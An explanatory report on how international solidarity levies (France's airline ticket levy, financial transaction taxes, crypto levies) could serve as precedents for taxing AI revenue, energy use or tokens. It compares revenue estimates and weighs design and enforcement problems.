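# International solidarity levies as precedents for taxing AI revenues

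## What a solidarity levy is, and how the airline ticket levy works

A solidarity levy is a tax that states collect under their own laws, often in coordination, and set aside for international purposes such as health or climate aid. The best-known example is the charge that France has added to airline tickets since 2006. It has helped fund Unitaid, an international agency that works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get in developing countries.

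Companies that sell artificial intelligence earn revenue from users in almost every country, but a few countries collect most of the tax on it. The UN has named the airline ticket levy as a model for sharing some of that money. How good a model it is depends on how the levy works and on what France did with the proceeds.

### The basic terms

The *tax base* is what a tax applies to, such as a €400 plane ticket from Paris to Nairobi. A *fixed levy* adds a set sum, say €4, whatever the fare. A *percentage levy* of 1% would also add €4 to this ticket, but €8 if the fare doubled. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed levy unless lawmakers keep raising it.

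*Earmarking* means reserving a levy's proceeds for a stated use, such as funding Unitaid, instead of paying them into the general budget. A later law can undo the earmarking.

A levy's *incidence* is who ultimately bears its cost, regardless of who pays it to the state. The airline pays the state the €4. If it raises the fare by €4, the passenger bears the whole cost; if it keeps the total price at €400, the airline's owners do. In a competitive market, the burden falls mostly on the side that responds less to price changes. Suppose passengers cut their trips by 0.5% when fares rise 1%, and airlines cut their seats by 2% when they earn 1% less per seat. Passengers then bear about 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%, of a small levy. In any case, airlines have little profit with which to absorb a tax. IATA, their trade association, puts the industry's average net profit margin for 2024 at 3.4%.

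### How the French levy works

A working group led by Jean-Pierre Landau, a French financial official, developed the idea in a 2004 report to President Jacques Chirac. The group considered several possible international taxes, and Chirac later championed the one on air tickets.

France began charging the airline ticket levy on 1 July 2006. Brookings' 2007 analysis, *Airline Solidarity Contribution*, gives the original rates. Passengers leaving a French airport paid €1 in economy and €10 in business or first class on flights within Europe, including domestic flights. On longer flights they paid €4 and €40. Passengers changing planes within 24 hours paid nothing, which protected Paris's role as a hub.

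The levy was cheap to collect because airlines already collected a civil aviation tax of €3.92 or €7.04 per passenger, depending on destination. The levy was added to this tax, and the only extra work was sorting passengers by cabin. The state put the money into a solidarity fund for development, which the French development agency managed, and the fund paid Unitaid. Under the original plan, Unitaid would receive 90% of the proceeds and a vaccine-financing facility the other 10%.

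Under the ticket levy, each government decides whom to charge and how much, and the only common element is a promise about where the money goes. The levy is therefore not a global tax. Brookings explains that a global tax would need most countries to agree on one uniform charge or to give an international body the power to impose it, and that no such tax has ever won that support.

By April 2007 eight countries had the levy in force: Chile, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, France, Madagascar, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Another 20 were working on one. Norway gave Unitaid part of the revenue from a tax on jet fuel, while Spain and the United Kingdom contributed from their ordinary budgets, the United Kingdom with a 20-year commitment. France was expected to raise nearly €180 million a year from the levy, and the other seven countries together raised about €22 million. Although the levy was coordinated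 internationally, close to nine-tenths of the ticket money was therefore expected to come from one country.

Poorer countries had reason to like this tax base, because a government that charges only international passengers in business and first class collects much of the money from foreigners. This advantage doesn't carry over easily to AI, since a levy on AI use in Mauritius would fall first on users there.

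### What it raised and what it bought

By 2012 the French levy was raising about €162–175 million a year. Unitaid has received over $2.5 billion from the levy since 2006, according to the UN. *L'aide publique au développement de la France en matière de santé*, a report by two French senators (Canévet and Daubet, 2026), puts Unitaid's income from all donors at nearly $4 billion, of which France supplied $2 billion, or about half.

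The UN's figure may be consistent with theirs if the other levy countries made up the difference, though this is a guess. If those seven countries had kept paying a combined €22 million a year for 19 years, they would have added about €420 million, or roughly half a billion dollars. A more exact breakdown is hard to get because the French fund began to mix ticket levy revenue with revenue from France's financial transaction tax.

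The money helped lower drug prices, among other things. Unitaid pools orders for medicines to get better terms from manufacturers. The official report on France's 2025 aid budget, published by the Assemblée nationale, says the price of some HIV treatments fell from over $10,000 in 2002 to under $45 in 2023. It credits the fall to Unitaid and the Global Fund, a much larger financier of work on the same three diseases. Unitaid was founded in 2006, so it can't be responsible for the whole fall.

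The French government has stated that the levy did not affect air traffic, but the expected effect would have been hard to detect. An estimated 70% of passengers paid €1, which is 1% of a €100 fare. If passengers fly 1% less for every 1% increase in price, traffic drops by 1%. Global air traffic had been growing by about 8% a year, fast enough to make up that loss in under seven weeks. The government's statement is probably a fair description of the traffic figures, but it is weak evidence that ticket levies do no harm. Testing that would require comparing French airports with similar ones across the border.

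Blom, Boerdijk and colleagues (2025), in *A fair share from aviation*, a study by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, modelled a large worldwide ticket levy that would raise €62 billion a year. They expect it to reduce demand for flights, cutting aviation's CO₂ emissions by 6%.

### What happened to the earmark

France first capped the earmark, then abolished it in 2025. From 2017, the solidarity fund received €738 million a year under the cap, with €210 million coming from the ticket tax and €528 million from the financial transaction tax.

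The fund had also come to support much more than Unitaid. According to the same budget report, its successor paid out €738 million in 2025, of which the Global Fund got €323 million, the Green Climate Fund €142 million, the vaccine facility €109 million and Unitaid €85 million, or under 12%. The original formula, 90% of some €180 million, would have given Unitaid about €160 million a year, but it received an average of €91 million a year between 2018 and 2024. Unitaid's French income had therefore fallen well below what the 2006 plan implied long before anyone changed the earmark.

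Article 125 of the finance law of February 2025 ended the assignment of ticket levy revenue to the solidarity fund. Canévet and Daubet explain that, since a reform of December 2021, France's framework law on budgets has allowed the state to assign a tax only to a body that has its own legal personality and a public mission linked to the tax. The solidarity fund met neither condition. All the ticket money now goes into the general budget, and parliament votes a separate budget line of the same €738 million, also called the solidarity fund for development. The senators see advantages in this because parliament can follow the spending more closely and has more control over it. The national audit office had been asking for the change for years.

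The law did not strictly require the earmark to end, though. *Amendement n° I-1539 (Rect)* (Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues, 2025), tabled by some thirty deputies from several parties, proposed assigning €738 million of ticket tax to the French development agency. The agency has legal personality, and the deputies argued that its work on climate and poverty linked it to aviation. Their amendment lapsed. An earlier attempt to save the earmark had passed the Assemblée nationale at first reading of the 2025 budget, but the final law dropped it. It seems fair to call the end of the earmark a political choice, although the law provided the occasion for it.

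The timing supports that reading, because France raised the tax steeply in March 2025, weeks after the earmark ended. The economy rate within Europe rose from €2.63 to €7.40, as ch-aviation reported, and the business-class rate rose to €30. The deputies' amendment lists €1,447 million beside the tax, apparently its expected yield for 2026. That is nearly seven times the €210 million that used to go to the solidarity fund, and the law no longer reserves any of the revenue for aid.

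The aid budget line has not been cut so far. The Sénat described it as protected while the government cut the rest of the 2026 aid budget, and Focus 2030's *2026 Finance Bill*, an analysis by a French advocacy group, confirms that the line's payments stay at the same level. But the foreign ministry has moved more of its other contributions into the line, so the same €738 million has to cover more.

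France paid Unitaid €85 million in 2025, the last instalment of a three-year pledge of €255 million. Canévet and Daubet report that French payments to Unitaid are down by 22%. If they measure the cut against that €85 million, France now pays about €66 million a year.

A common finding about such levies is that they are steadier than aid budgets but raise little. Both are true of France. The €738 million stayed level while the aid budget shrank by 48% from 2021, according to Focus 2030. The ticket tax's €210 million was small compared with the €1.5 billion that France spent on health aid in 2024. But ticket sales can't explain the steadiness, since the same €738 million came in during the pandemic, when most aircraft were idle. The total stayed level because of a political decision to fix it, and governments could make the same decision about an ordinary budget line, as France has done for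 two years.

### The attempt to scale up

The Global Solidarity Levies Task Force, launched at the COP28 climate summit in November 2023 and led by France, Kenya and Barbados, designs levies that countries could adopt together to pay for climate action and development. Aviation is an obvious place to start because much of the system for taxing it already exists. In the Addis Tax Initiative's *From tax justice to climate action*, Brice Roinsard, a programme manager at the Task Force, counts at least 52 countries with some form of aviation tax. By contrast, Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies* (2026) lists levies on shipping, plastics and cryptocurrency among those that still need deeper technical work and international coordination.

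In June 2025 eight countries launched a coalition to tax "premium flyers" (passengers in business and first class and on private jets). By the COP30 summit that November, according to the summit's organisers, it had nine members: Benin, Djibouti, France, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Spain. Antigua and Barbuda, Brazil, Fiji and Vanuatu were observers. Barbados, which co-chairs the Task Force, had not joined as a member.

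Blom and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the revenue from a worldwide ticket levy would be raised in high-income countries. The coalition's nine members include only two large high-income countries, France and Spain, so a worldwide revenue figure is of little use for estimating what the coalition could raise.

COP31, in November 2026, did not change that, and each state still has to legislate its own levies. *COP31 coalition pressing for new levies and taxes on fossil fuels* (Heath, 2026) reported that seven governments (the UK, Kenya, South Sudan, Spain, Timor-Leste, Tuvalu and Vanuatu) urged the summit to consider "targeted, small levies" on polluting sectors, which could raise about $129 billion a year by 2035. The UK is a significant addition, but France was not on the list. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the summit closed without its planned pact and that even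 the draft lacked clear language on scaling up climate finance.

#### The revenue estimates

The best-known revenue figures come from the CE Delft study, which the Task Force requested. Blom and colleagues compared several designs, and their headline results assume middling rates and worldwide coverage:

| Levy | Revenue per year | Cut in aviation CO₂ | Legal feasibility | Risk that flyers avoid it |
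|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, commercial flights | €84 billion | 10% | Medium | High |
| Tickets | €62 billion | 6% | High | Low if charged on the whole journey |
| Fuel, private jets | €6 billion | Modest | High | High |

A fuel levy does better than a ticket levy on revenue and emissions because it also pushes airlines to burn less fuel. But many bilateral air agreements exempt fuel from tax, and aircraft can fill up in countries outside the scheme, a practice called tankering. Blom and colleagues therefore recommend a ticket levy that imitates a fuel levy, with higher rates for longer flights and business-class seats.

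The private-jet figure needs care because a much larger one is also cited. Climate Home News' *Coalition set sights on taxing luxury air travel to fund climate action* gives €41 billion from private-jet fuel and €37 billion from premium tickets, which add up to the €78 billion that IATA quotes as CE Delft's estimate for a premium-flyer levy.

The €6 billion and €41 billion figures for taxing private jet fuel have the same tax base, so the larger one almost certainly assumes a far higher rate. Private jets account for about 2% of aviation emissions. The commercial fuel levy raises €84 billion from the other 98%, or roughly €0.9 billion for each percentage point of emissions. Private jets would pay €3 billion per point under the lower figure, about three and a half times the commercial rate, and over €20 billion per point under the higher one, about 24 times the commercial rate.

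It also depends on jet owners continuing to fly and to buy fuel where the levy applies. Blom and colleagues think owners will likely keep flying, since people who fly privately barely respond to price. It is doubtful that they will keep buying fuel there, at least if the coalition is small, because the risk of tankering is high, so €6 billion is the safer estimate.

#### The airlines' objections

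IATA's first objection is to the levy's size. At €78 billion (over $90 billion), it would be about three times the airline industry's 2024 profit of $32.4 billion. But with margins of 3.4%, airlines would have to pass most of the levy on to passengers, and the comparison with profit would be a strong objection only if airlines bore the levy themselves.

The Task Force says the levies won't raise the cost of living for ordinary citizens. IATA replies that premium cabins keep many routes viable, so taxing them would raise fares for everyone. That could well happen on some routes, but IATA doesn't estimate how much fares would rise.

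IATA also complained that the Task Force had released no assessment of the effects on the countries it wants to help. In the CE Delft study, which partly answers this complaint, Blom and colleagues find that small island states dependent on tourism are especially exposed, and propose giving them a share of the revenue. When the coalition issued its declaration in November 2025, IATA (2025) said there was still no credible analysis of the harm, and added that the levies "don't directly lead to emissions reductions". Blom and colleagues find that ticket levies in general do cut emissions, but acknowledge that charges aimed at the rich cut them less, because the rich keep flying.

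CORSIA is the UN scheme under which airlines pay to offset the growth in their emissions on international flights. IATA argues that states agreed to make it the only market-based climate measure for those flights. One reply is that CORSIA pays for offsets and raises no general fund for poorer countries. That reply is weaker because the Task Force presents its levies as climate policy as well as a source of money.

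IATA's remaining objection is that nothing guarantees how governments will spend the money, a complaint GreenAir News also records. Willie Walsh, its director general, said that such taxes "simply go to the general exchequer", with little of the money reaching climate adaptation. In reply, the Task Force can cite the nearly two decades in which French ticket money went to health and climate funds. But France, which co-chairs the Task Force and invented the levy, ended that arrangement four months before the coalition's launch.

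## Taxes on financial transactions

France also taxes purchases of shares, and for years that tax put more money into its solidarity fund than its tax on plane tickets did. It is a financial transaction tax (FTT), a small percentage tax on purchases of shares, bonds, derivatives or currency. Capelle-Blancard and Persaud (2025), in *Levies on Equity Transactions to Finance Climate Action*, count about 30 countries that tax share trading. Economists have discussed a worldwide FTT since the 1970s, but none exists, largely because many kinds of trading can move to places without the tax.

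### Tobin's currency tax

James Tobin, an American economist, proposed a tax on currency exchange in 1972, as the postwar system of fixed exchange rates was breaking down. He wanted to slow speculation by taxing frequent traders far more than occasional ones. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that buys dollars to build a factory and converts the money back ten years later pays about 0.2% in total. A speculator who moves into dollars and out again every working day pays 0.2% some 250 times a year, which adds up to about half the sum invested.

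Tobin regarded the revenue from his tax as a by-product. In the 1990s anti-poverty campaigners made it the main reason for the tax, and in 2001 Tobin complained that they were misusing his name. Sony Kapoor wrote a report for a campaign group called the Tobin Tax Network in 2004. Stamp Out Poverty's *Levies on equity transactions to finance climate action* (2025) still lists that report. The French Foreign Ministry later published an expert report with a detailed assessment of a "Global Solidarity Levy" on financial transactions.

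The two aims conflict, since a tax that stops a speculative trade collects nothing from it. A currency tax is also hard for one country to impose alone. Banks can swap euros for dollars in London, Singapore or New York, and there is no central register where the buyer has to record the purchase. A tax that covered only some of these cities would push trading towards the others.

### The European attempt

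The most serious multinational attempt began on 28 September 2011, when the European Commission proposed a harmonised FTT for the whole EU (European Commission, *The history of the proposal on Financial Transaction Tax*, 2018). The minimum rates were 0.1% on shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. The proposal left out ordinary currency exchange, the only thing Tobin had wanted to tax.

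The European Commission expected the tax to raise €57 billion a year, a large sum compared with the EU's 2015 budget of €145 billion. But Capelle-Blancard and Persaud note that two-thirds of that revenue was to come from derivatives. Two banks can sign a derivative contract almost anywhere, so most of the expected revenue depended on the part of the tax base that could move most easily.

EU tax laws need unanimity, and Britain and Sweden were firmly opposed. Van der Made reported in *Commission proposal for FTT in Europe shot down by member states* that finance ministers rejected the plan at a meeting in Copenhagen on 30 March 2012. Eleven states, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, then tried to go ahead through "enhanced cooperation", which lets some EU members adopt common rules without the rest. The Commission proposed a version for them in February 2013, with expected revenue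 of €30–35 billion.

The eleven countries had to agree unanimously on one tax, so each had a veto, whereas the countries with a ticket levy each set their own rates.

The participating countries also faced a legal objection to taxing banks outside their borders. Under the 2013 design, a bank in London would have owed the tax when it traded with a bank in Frankfurt, even though Britain had stayed out. Britain sued, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2014 as premature because the tax did not exist yet. The court did not decide whether the design was lawful, but the Council's lawyers had already advised that taxing such banks exceeded the participants' jurisdiction.

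By the end of 2014, according to the EU legislation tracker Parltrack, the group was discussing a narrower first stage whose effects it could assess before widening the tax. Estonia left in 2016. In 2019 Germany suggested settling for a French-style tax on shares alone. This compromise made the tax workable but removed much of its original purpose, and Austria objected that it would burden small investors and spare speculators.

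The European Commission's 2013 proposal for a financial transaction tax (FTT) has in practice been abandoned. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, a European Parliament briefing, reports that by June 2023 the Commission saw little prospect of agreement. In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, within six months according to Orbitax's *European Commission Withdrawing Proposals on Financial Transactions Tax, Misuse of Shell Entities*. Agence Europe's *MEPs express frustration at European Commission’s withdrawal of five proposals* describes protests by members of the European Parliament the following February. The idea of an FTT still has supporters, and *The Future Financing of the European Union*, a study of new revenue for the EU budget from 2028, includes FTTs among its options.

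### Why Sweden's tax failed and Britain's works

From 1984 Sweden taxed share trades that went through Swedish brokers. It doubled the rate in 1986, which brought the tax on buying and then selling a share to 2%. Investors could avoid the tax by using a broker in London, and by 1990 more than half of Swedish share trading had moved there. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

Britain charges 0.5% on purchases of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives or the trade happens. In an example from Capelle-Blancard and Persaud, an American who buys a BP share through a bank account in Hong Kong owes the tax. The clearing house, which completes the trade and transfers the share, collects it automatically. A buyer who doesn't pay has no legal title to the share, so foreign investors have a strong reason to pay. Nearly half of those who pay live abroad. The tax raises about $5 billion a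 year.

Britain can tax trades in BP shares without other countries' agreement because BP remains a British company wherever its shares are traded. This explains much of the contrast between the global proposals and the national taxes. However, investors can avoid the tax by buying a derivative that pays out as BP's share price rises, instead of buying the shares.

Capelle-Blancard and Persaud propose to close that gap by making untaxed derivative contracts unenforceable in the courts of the country that charges the tax. That threat should work on a bank that needs British courts to collect its winnings, but it seems much weaker against two foreign banks whose contract is under New York law. The British method is also difficult to apply to AI, because a customer who pays for an AI model's answers acquires no registered title that a court could refuse to recognise.

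### What the French tax did to trading

France adopted the British approach in 2012. Its tax applies to shares in French companies worth over €1 billion. According to AMAFI, a French financial industry association, a purchase is taxable only if ownership changes on the settlement date. Someone who buys a share in the morning and sells it in the afternoon therefore pays no tax, which exempts most high-frequency trading (automated trading that holds shares for minutes or less). The rate began at 0.2%, rose to 0.3% in 2017 and has been 0.4% since 1 April 2025.

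Several research teams measured the effect by comparing taxed shares with similar untaxed ones before and after the tax began, and attributing the difference in how they changed to the tax. A 2016 study by Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk used three comparison groups over periods of up to a year: smaller French companies, foreign companies on the same exchange, and German companies. It found no significant effect on volatility or on how far a large trade moves the price. A 2017 study by Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann, which used records of individual trades, found that trading volume fell by about 10% on average.

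Capelle-Blancard and Persaud put the fall in volume across the studies at 10–20%, far smaller than Sweden's, and found no discernible further fall when the rate rose in 2017. Their summary that liquidity did not suffer is slightly too strong, because some studies found reduced market depth, meaning fewer shares on offer near the current price. The studies may also overstate the fall in volume if investors switched from taxed shares to the untaxed comparison group.

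AMAFI suggests the increase to 0.4% may have hurt liquidity. That is possible, since the 2012 studies can't establish what happens at double the original rate.

In 2022 the tax raised €1,891 million, of which €528 million, or 28%, went to the solidarity fund. The amount going to the fund was capped, so the aid budget gained nothing when revenue rose. Since 2025 no fixed part of the tax has gone to aid.

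### Why the revenue estimates differ so much

Capelle-Blancard and Persaud estimate that existing taxes on share trading raise about $17 billion a year, and that a worldwide rate of 0.5% would add $87 billion. The Task Force commissioned their study, and Persaud has long argued for such taxes, but their method is open and easy to check.

The estimate starts with world share trading of $171 trillion in 2022 and assumes that the tax reduces it by 20%, to $137 trillion. It also assumes that only 15% of the remaining trading is taxable, as in France. French revenue of €1,891 million at a 0.3% rate implies taxed purchases of €630 billion, out of more than €4,300 billion. That leaves about $20.5 trillion worldwide, and a 0.5% tax on it would raise about $103 billion. The published total is $104 billion because the calculation treats countries that already have the tax slightly differently.

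The $17 billion also comes mostly from this model, since few countries publish what they collect. For Britain the model gives $3.8 billion, below the $5 billion the tax actually raises.

Two larger figures, $270 billion and $418 billion a year, also circulate. The first may reflect a different assumption about how much trading escapes the tax. The same model gives $274 billion if that share is about 60%, as in Britain, instead of 85%. The model's most optimistic case for shares, in which trading falls by 10%, gives $308 billion. Reaching $418 billion therefore requires a higher rate, a more generous assumption about trading, or a wider base that includes bonds and derivatives.

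| Tax | Rate | Main assumption | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, shares, bonds and derivatives | 0.1%; derivatives 0.01% | Two-thirds comes from derivatives | €57 billion |
| World, shares only | 0.5% | Trading falls 20%; 85% of the rest escapes | $103 billion |
| World, shares only | 0.5% | Trading falls 20%; 60% of the rest escapes | $274 billion |
| World, shares only | 0.5% | Trading falls 50%; 85% of the rest escapes | $64 billion |

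Revenue estimates for taxes with broader bases vary greatly. Capelle-Blancard and Persaud cite an Institute of Development Studies review in which estimates for a global tax on spot and forward markets range from $147 billion to $1.63 trillion. They say earlier estimates typically assumed losses of about 20% from exemptions and evasion, far below what France has experienced.

Capelle-Blancard and Persaud's weakest assumption is that trading falls by 20% whatever the tax rate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Transactions costs, volume, and revenue estimates from a financial transaction tax* calculates that a 0.5% tax on American shares would raise $230 billion if traders did not respond, $74 billion if they responded moderately and $24 billion if they responded strongly. The tax would therefore reach only 32% of the original trading with a moderate response and 10% with a strong one. Capelle-Blancard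 and Persaud's two assumptions together leave 12% of the original trading taxed. This is close to the Institute's strong-response case, so the 20% figure matters less than it first appears.

The uncertainty is greater for other products. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (2025) assumed that relocation and evasion would range from 10% to 90%, depending on the product.

The larger problem with the $87 billion is political, because the United States would supply $51 billion of it and the EU only $7.4 billion. A coalition without the United States would lose more than half the money. The $87 billion is also total government revenue, not aid. If every government passed on 28% to aid, as France did in 2022, the extra money for aid would be about $24 billion.

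### A levy on crypto-assets

Crypto-assets such as bitcoin are harder to tax than shares because they can change hands without a bank, and many have no issuer. The Task Force commissioned experts to design a levy on them. Their report, *Toward a Crypto Solidarity Levy*, was the subject of a July 2026 webinar. According to the Addis Tax Initiative's *Cryptocurrency solidarity levies*, the experts favour a low-rate levy on transactions, with a higher rate for energy-intensive assets such as bitcoin.

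The experts leave the details of collection to governments, but exchanges and brokers are the obvious collectors because they already handle the trades. India, for instance, requires tax to be deducted at source on many crypto transactions.

*Recommendations on Crypto-Asset Levy* (Falcão, Bernt and Noked, 2026) relies on the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), an OECD standard for sharing tax information, to locate transactions. Under CARF, an exchange identifies each customer, who certifies where they live for tax purposes. The exchange reports the customer's transactions to its local tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's home country. Kenya's tax authority would therefore receive data on a Kenyan resident's trades on an exchange in Singapore, provided both countries take part.

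More than 70 jurisdictions are adopting CARF or an equivalent, with large waves expected in 2027 and 2028. Singapore, Switzerland, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates, where many crypto firms are incorporated, are in the second wave. CARF only supplies information, so the home country still has to calculate and collect the tax.

Illinois, for example, is due to introduce a similar tax on 1 January 2027. PwC's *Illinois enacts transaction tax on cryptocurrency* explains that brokers must use their customer records to work out which transactions belong to Illinois, and that customers must report the tax themselves if a broker doesn't collect it. An industry group sued in July 2026 to block the law, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *First in the Nation Illinois Digital Asset Tax Faces Constitutional Challenge* (2026).

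The experts expect evasion, but their briefing gives no percentage for it. They rate a transaction levy as highly enforceable where exchanges report the trades. Tax authorities can see little once a customer moves assets to a self-hosted wallet, which is software the customer controls without an exchange. Direct trades between individuals and some automated trading systems are also hard to capture. A high rate would give people more reason to use these routes, which is a good argument for the low rate.

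Revenue estimates are tentative. The European Commission thinks a 0.1% tax on crypto transactions could raise €3–4 billion a year across the EU, according to Focus Gaming News (*EU gambling tax ambitions increase*). The Council presidency left the tax out of the plan for the next EU budget that it presented in June 2026, according to Butler (2026, *EU Draft Budget Omits Digital Tax, Outlines New Revenues*).

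The crypto levy is closer in design to Sweden's tax than to Britain's, because it depends on intermediaries rather than a register of owners. Information sharing between countries is meant to stop customers from avoiding the levy by using a foreign broker, as Swedish investors did. A levy on AI use could work similarly where a company bills customers for access to a model. It would miss a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, just as the crypto levy would miss trades between self-hosted wallets.

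## Proposed levies on AI use, revenue and energy

No country appears to charge a levy on AI to pay for aid abroad, but there are similar proposals. In July 2025 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) that technology companies donate a small share of their sales to help poorer countries use AI. The same month Laurence Tubiana, who co-leads the Task Force, suggested that governments consider levies on AI because it uses so much energy. Irwin, Wu and Barez's *Position* (2026) argues for research on a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens (pieces of text) that AI companies bill to their customers. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, wants a levy on AI revenue in Europe, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*.

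| Proposal | Tax base | Rate | Collector | Beneficiary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN contribution | "Relevant technology transactions" | 0.01–0.05% | None; companies donate | Countries with little AI capacity | No |
| Tubiana's levy | AI, because of its energy use | None given | Presumably national governments | Climate action | Yes |
| Token tax | Customers' bills for tokens | A percentage, 10% in an example | Governments, using cloud companies' records | The country where the customer is | Yes |
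| Mistral's levy | AI revenue in Europe | 1–5%, unconfirmed | Not specified | European culture | Yes |

Only Tubiana's suggestion is both compulsory and international, as a solidarity levy has to be, and it is also the least developed.

### The UN's voluntary contribution

The General Assembly had asked Guterres for voluntary options, so his report calls the contribution "donation-based rather than taxation-based". The money would go to a proposed Global Fund for AI. Starting with $1–3 billion, the Fund would spend two to four years helping a group of the least equipped countries acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national AI strategy. It would close once it had met its goals.

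Guterres cites two models, the ticket charge that funds Unitaid and the universal service funds that many countries use to extend telephone and internet access. Both normally rely on compulsory payments. Airlines must collect the French ticket levy even in a bad year. The charge for the UN's consortium is similarly small and spread over many sales, but companies would have no legal duty to pay it and could leave the consortium whenever they liked.

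At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true of a company with annual sales above $300 billion, such as Amazon. But 1% is 20 to 100 times the rate in his own report.

There is little sign of the money so far. In July Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the Fund "soon", and UN News' *Guterres* (2026) mentions no pledges. A summit in Barbados in November urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no sums. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so most of the fundraising will fall to his successor.

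The rates in the UN report are so low that the contribution needs a very large base. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at 0.01%, or $6 trillion at 0.05%. AI companies alone fall far short of either amount. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would contribute between $5 million and $25 million a year.

A levy on the largest platforms could get closer. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, cites an analysis of six technology giants that together earned $11 trillion from 2015 to 2024, or about $1.1 trillion a year. A 0.05% levy on that amount would raise $550 million a year, or $2.2 billion over four years. It would raise more if "relevant technology transactions" included goods and payments that pass through the platforms, but the UN report doesn't define the term.

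A higher rate would help much more than adding donors. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. A company with $50 billion of such revenue would pay $1.5 billion a year, half of Guterres's target.

### Taxing AI's electricity

Tubiana made the suggestion in an interview with the Guardian, part of which appears in e-mc2.gr's *Tax on AI and crypto could fund climate action*. She was firm that governments should tax cryptocurrency, but said only that they should consider levies on AI. The Task Force also seems to have put cryptocurrency first. It commissioned the crypto report at about the time of the interview, according to the Addis Tax Initiative, and no similar report on AI seems to have followed.

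An advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already measure it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The paper also notes that AI is hard to separate from everything else a data centre does. For example, a search engine uses electricity to answer queries that may later help train an AI model. Taxing all data-centre electricity would avoid that problem, but it would also tax computing that has nothing to do with AI.

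The bigger difficulty is that data centres can move. Tubiana conceded this, according to Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*. In a Taipei Times column, Mark Gongloff cites the business scholar Robert Bikel, who argues that companies would treat a low tax as one more cost and respond to a high one by building in countries with laxer rules. Emissions could then be higher than without the tax. Aviation is less exposed because an airline selling flights to Paris has to land there, whereas a data centre in Texas can serve users in Paris.

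An energy levy would also raise money in the wrong places for this purpose. The country that hosts the data centre would collect the revenue, and a country that uses AI but hosts no data centres would get nothing unless the hosts chose to share. Efficiency gains would help the climate but shrink the revenue. Irwin and colleagues make the same point about revenue from a tax on computation. If a company halves the computation needed to write the same piece of code, its tax also halves.

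### How the token tax would work

Irwin and colleagues would charge the tax where the customer is. If a customer in Argentina pays $1 for tokens and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes Argentina 10 cents, wherever its servers are. Small AI companies would be exempt. Sales between businesses would be too, because the tax is meant to fall on final consumption. The business exemption follows standard tax theory, but it is hard to reconcile with their main worry, that companies will replace taxed workers with lightly taxed AI. A company that did so for its internal work would apparently pay no token tax.

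An AI company knows more than anyone else about how many tokens it has processed, so it has opportunities to cheat. It could count the same text as fewer tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden "reasoning" tokens that a model generates before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit, each for use when the one before it fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own record of token use, and the tax authority compares this with the AI company's figures. Nobody needs to look inside the model, so this is called a black-box audit.
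2. If the authority can't verify the count, it charges a "norm" rate based on average use for that type of model and language. The idea comes from Norway, which has used norms of this kind in taxing oil.
3. As a last resort, the law requires the AI company to show outside auditors how it generates and counts tokens. This is a white-box audit.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are still research problems, so for now every audit would have to be the most intrusive kind. The first stage also works best when the cloud company is independent of the AI developer, but Google runs its own models on its own cloud. Irwin and colleagues apply the same duties to a combined company, which would then be checking itself.

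A percentage tax may not need all of this, though. To charge 10% of a bill, the authority mainly needs to know the bill, which payment records show. Token counts matter more for a fixed charge per token, or for flat monthly subscriptions where the authority wants heavy users to pay more.

Auditing bills cannot cover companies that run free models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues call a core issue for their scheme. They suggest an international register of advanced AI chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Neither exists on the necessary scale, and a register would need the cooperation of the countries where most of the chips are. The gap is also substantial, since Wossnig reports that freely available Chinese models led the download charts by early 2026. A high token tax would push more customers towards these models.

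The cost could also fall on the people a solidarity levy is meant to help. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices might exclude users who can barely afford AI, which would widen the divide that the UN's Fund is supposed to narrow.

### Why a fixed charge suits AI badly

Inflation slowly erodes the value of France's fixed ticket levy. A fixed levy per AI token would instead grow relative to the price, and much faster, because token prices are falling. Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes whom Wossnig cites, estimates that per-token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year.

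Even if prices fell much more slowly, a fixed levy could exceed the price of the tokens within two years. Suppose a batch of tokens costs $1 and the levy on it is fixed at 1 cent, or 1% of the price. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the batch then costs 7.7 cents and the levy is 13% of the price. After a second year at that rate, the batch costs about 0.6 cents and the levy is 169% of the price. At Friedman's rate, the levy would reach 200% of the price after one year.

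AI companies could also easily reduce what they owe under a fixed charge per token. Friedman points out that they write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could lower the count without changing the service.

Some politicians have proposed a fixed charge. Tom Steyer, for example, suggested a fraction of a cent per unit of data while running for governor of California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

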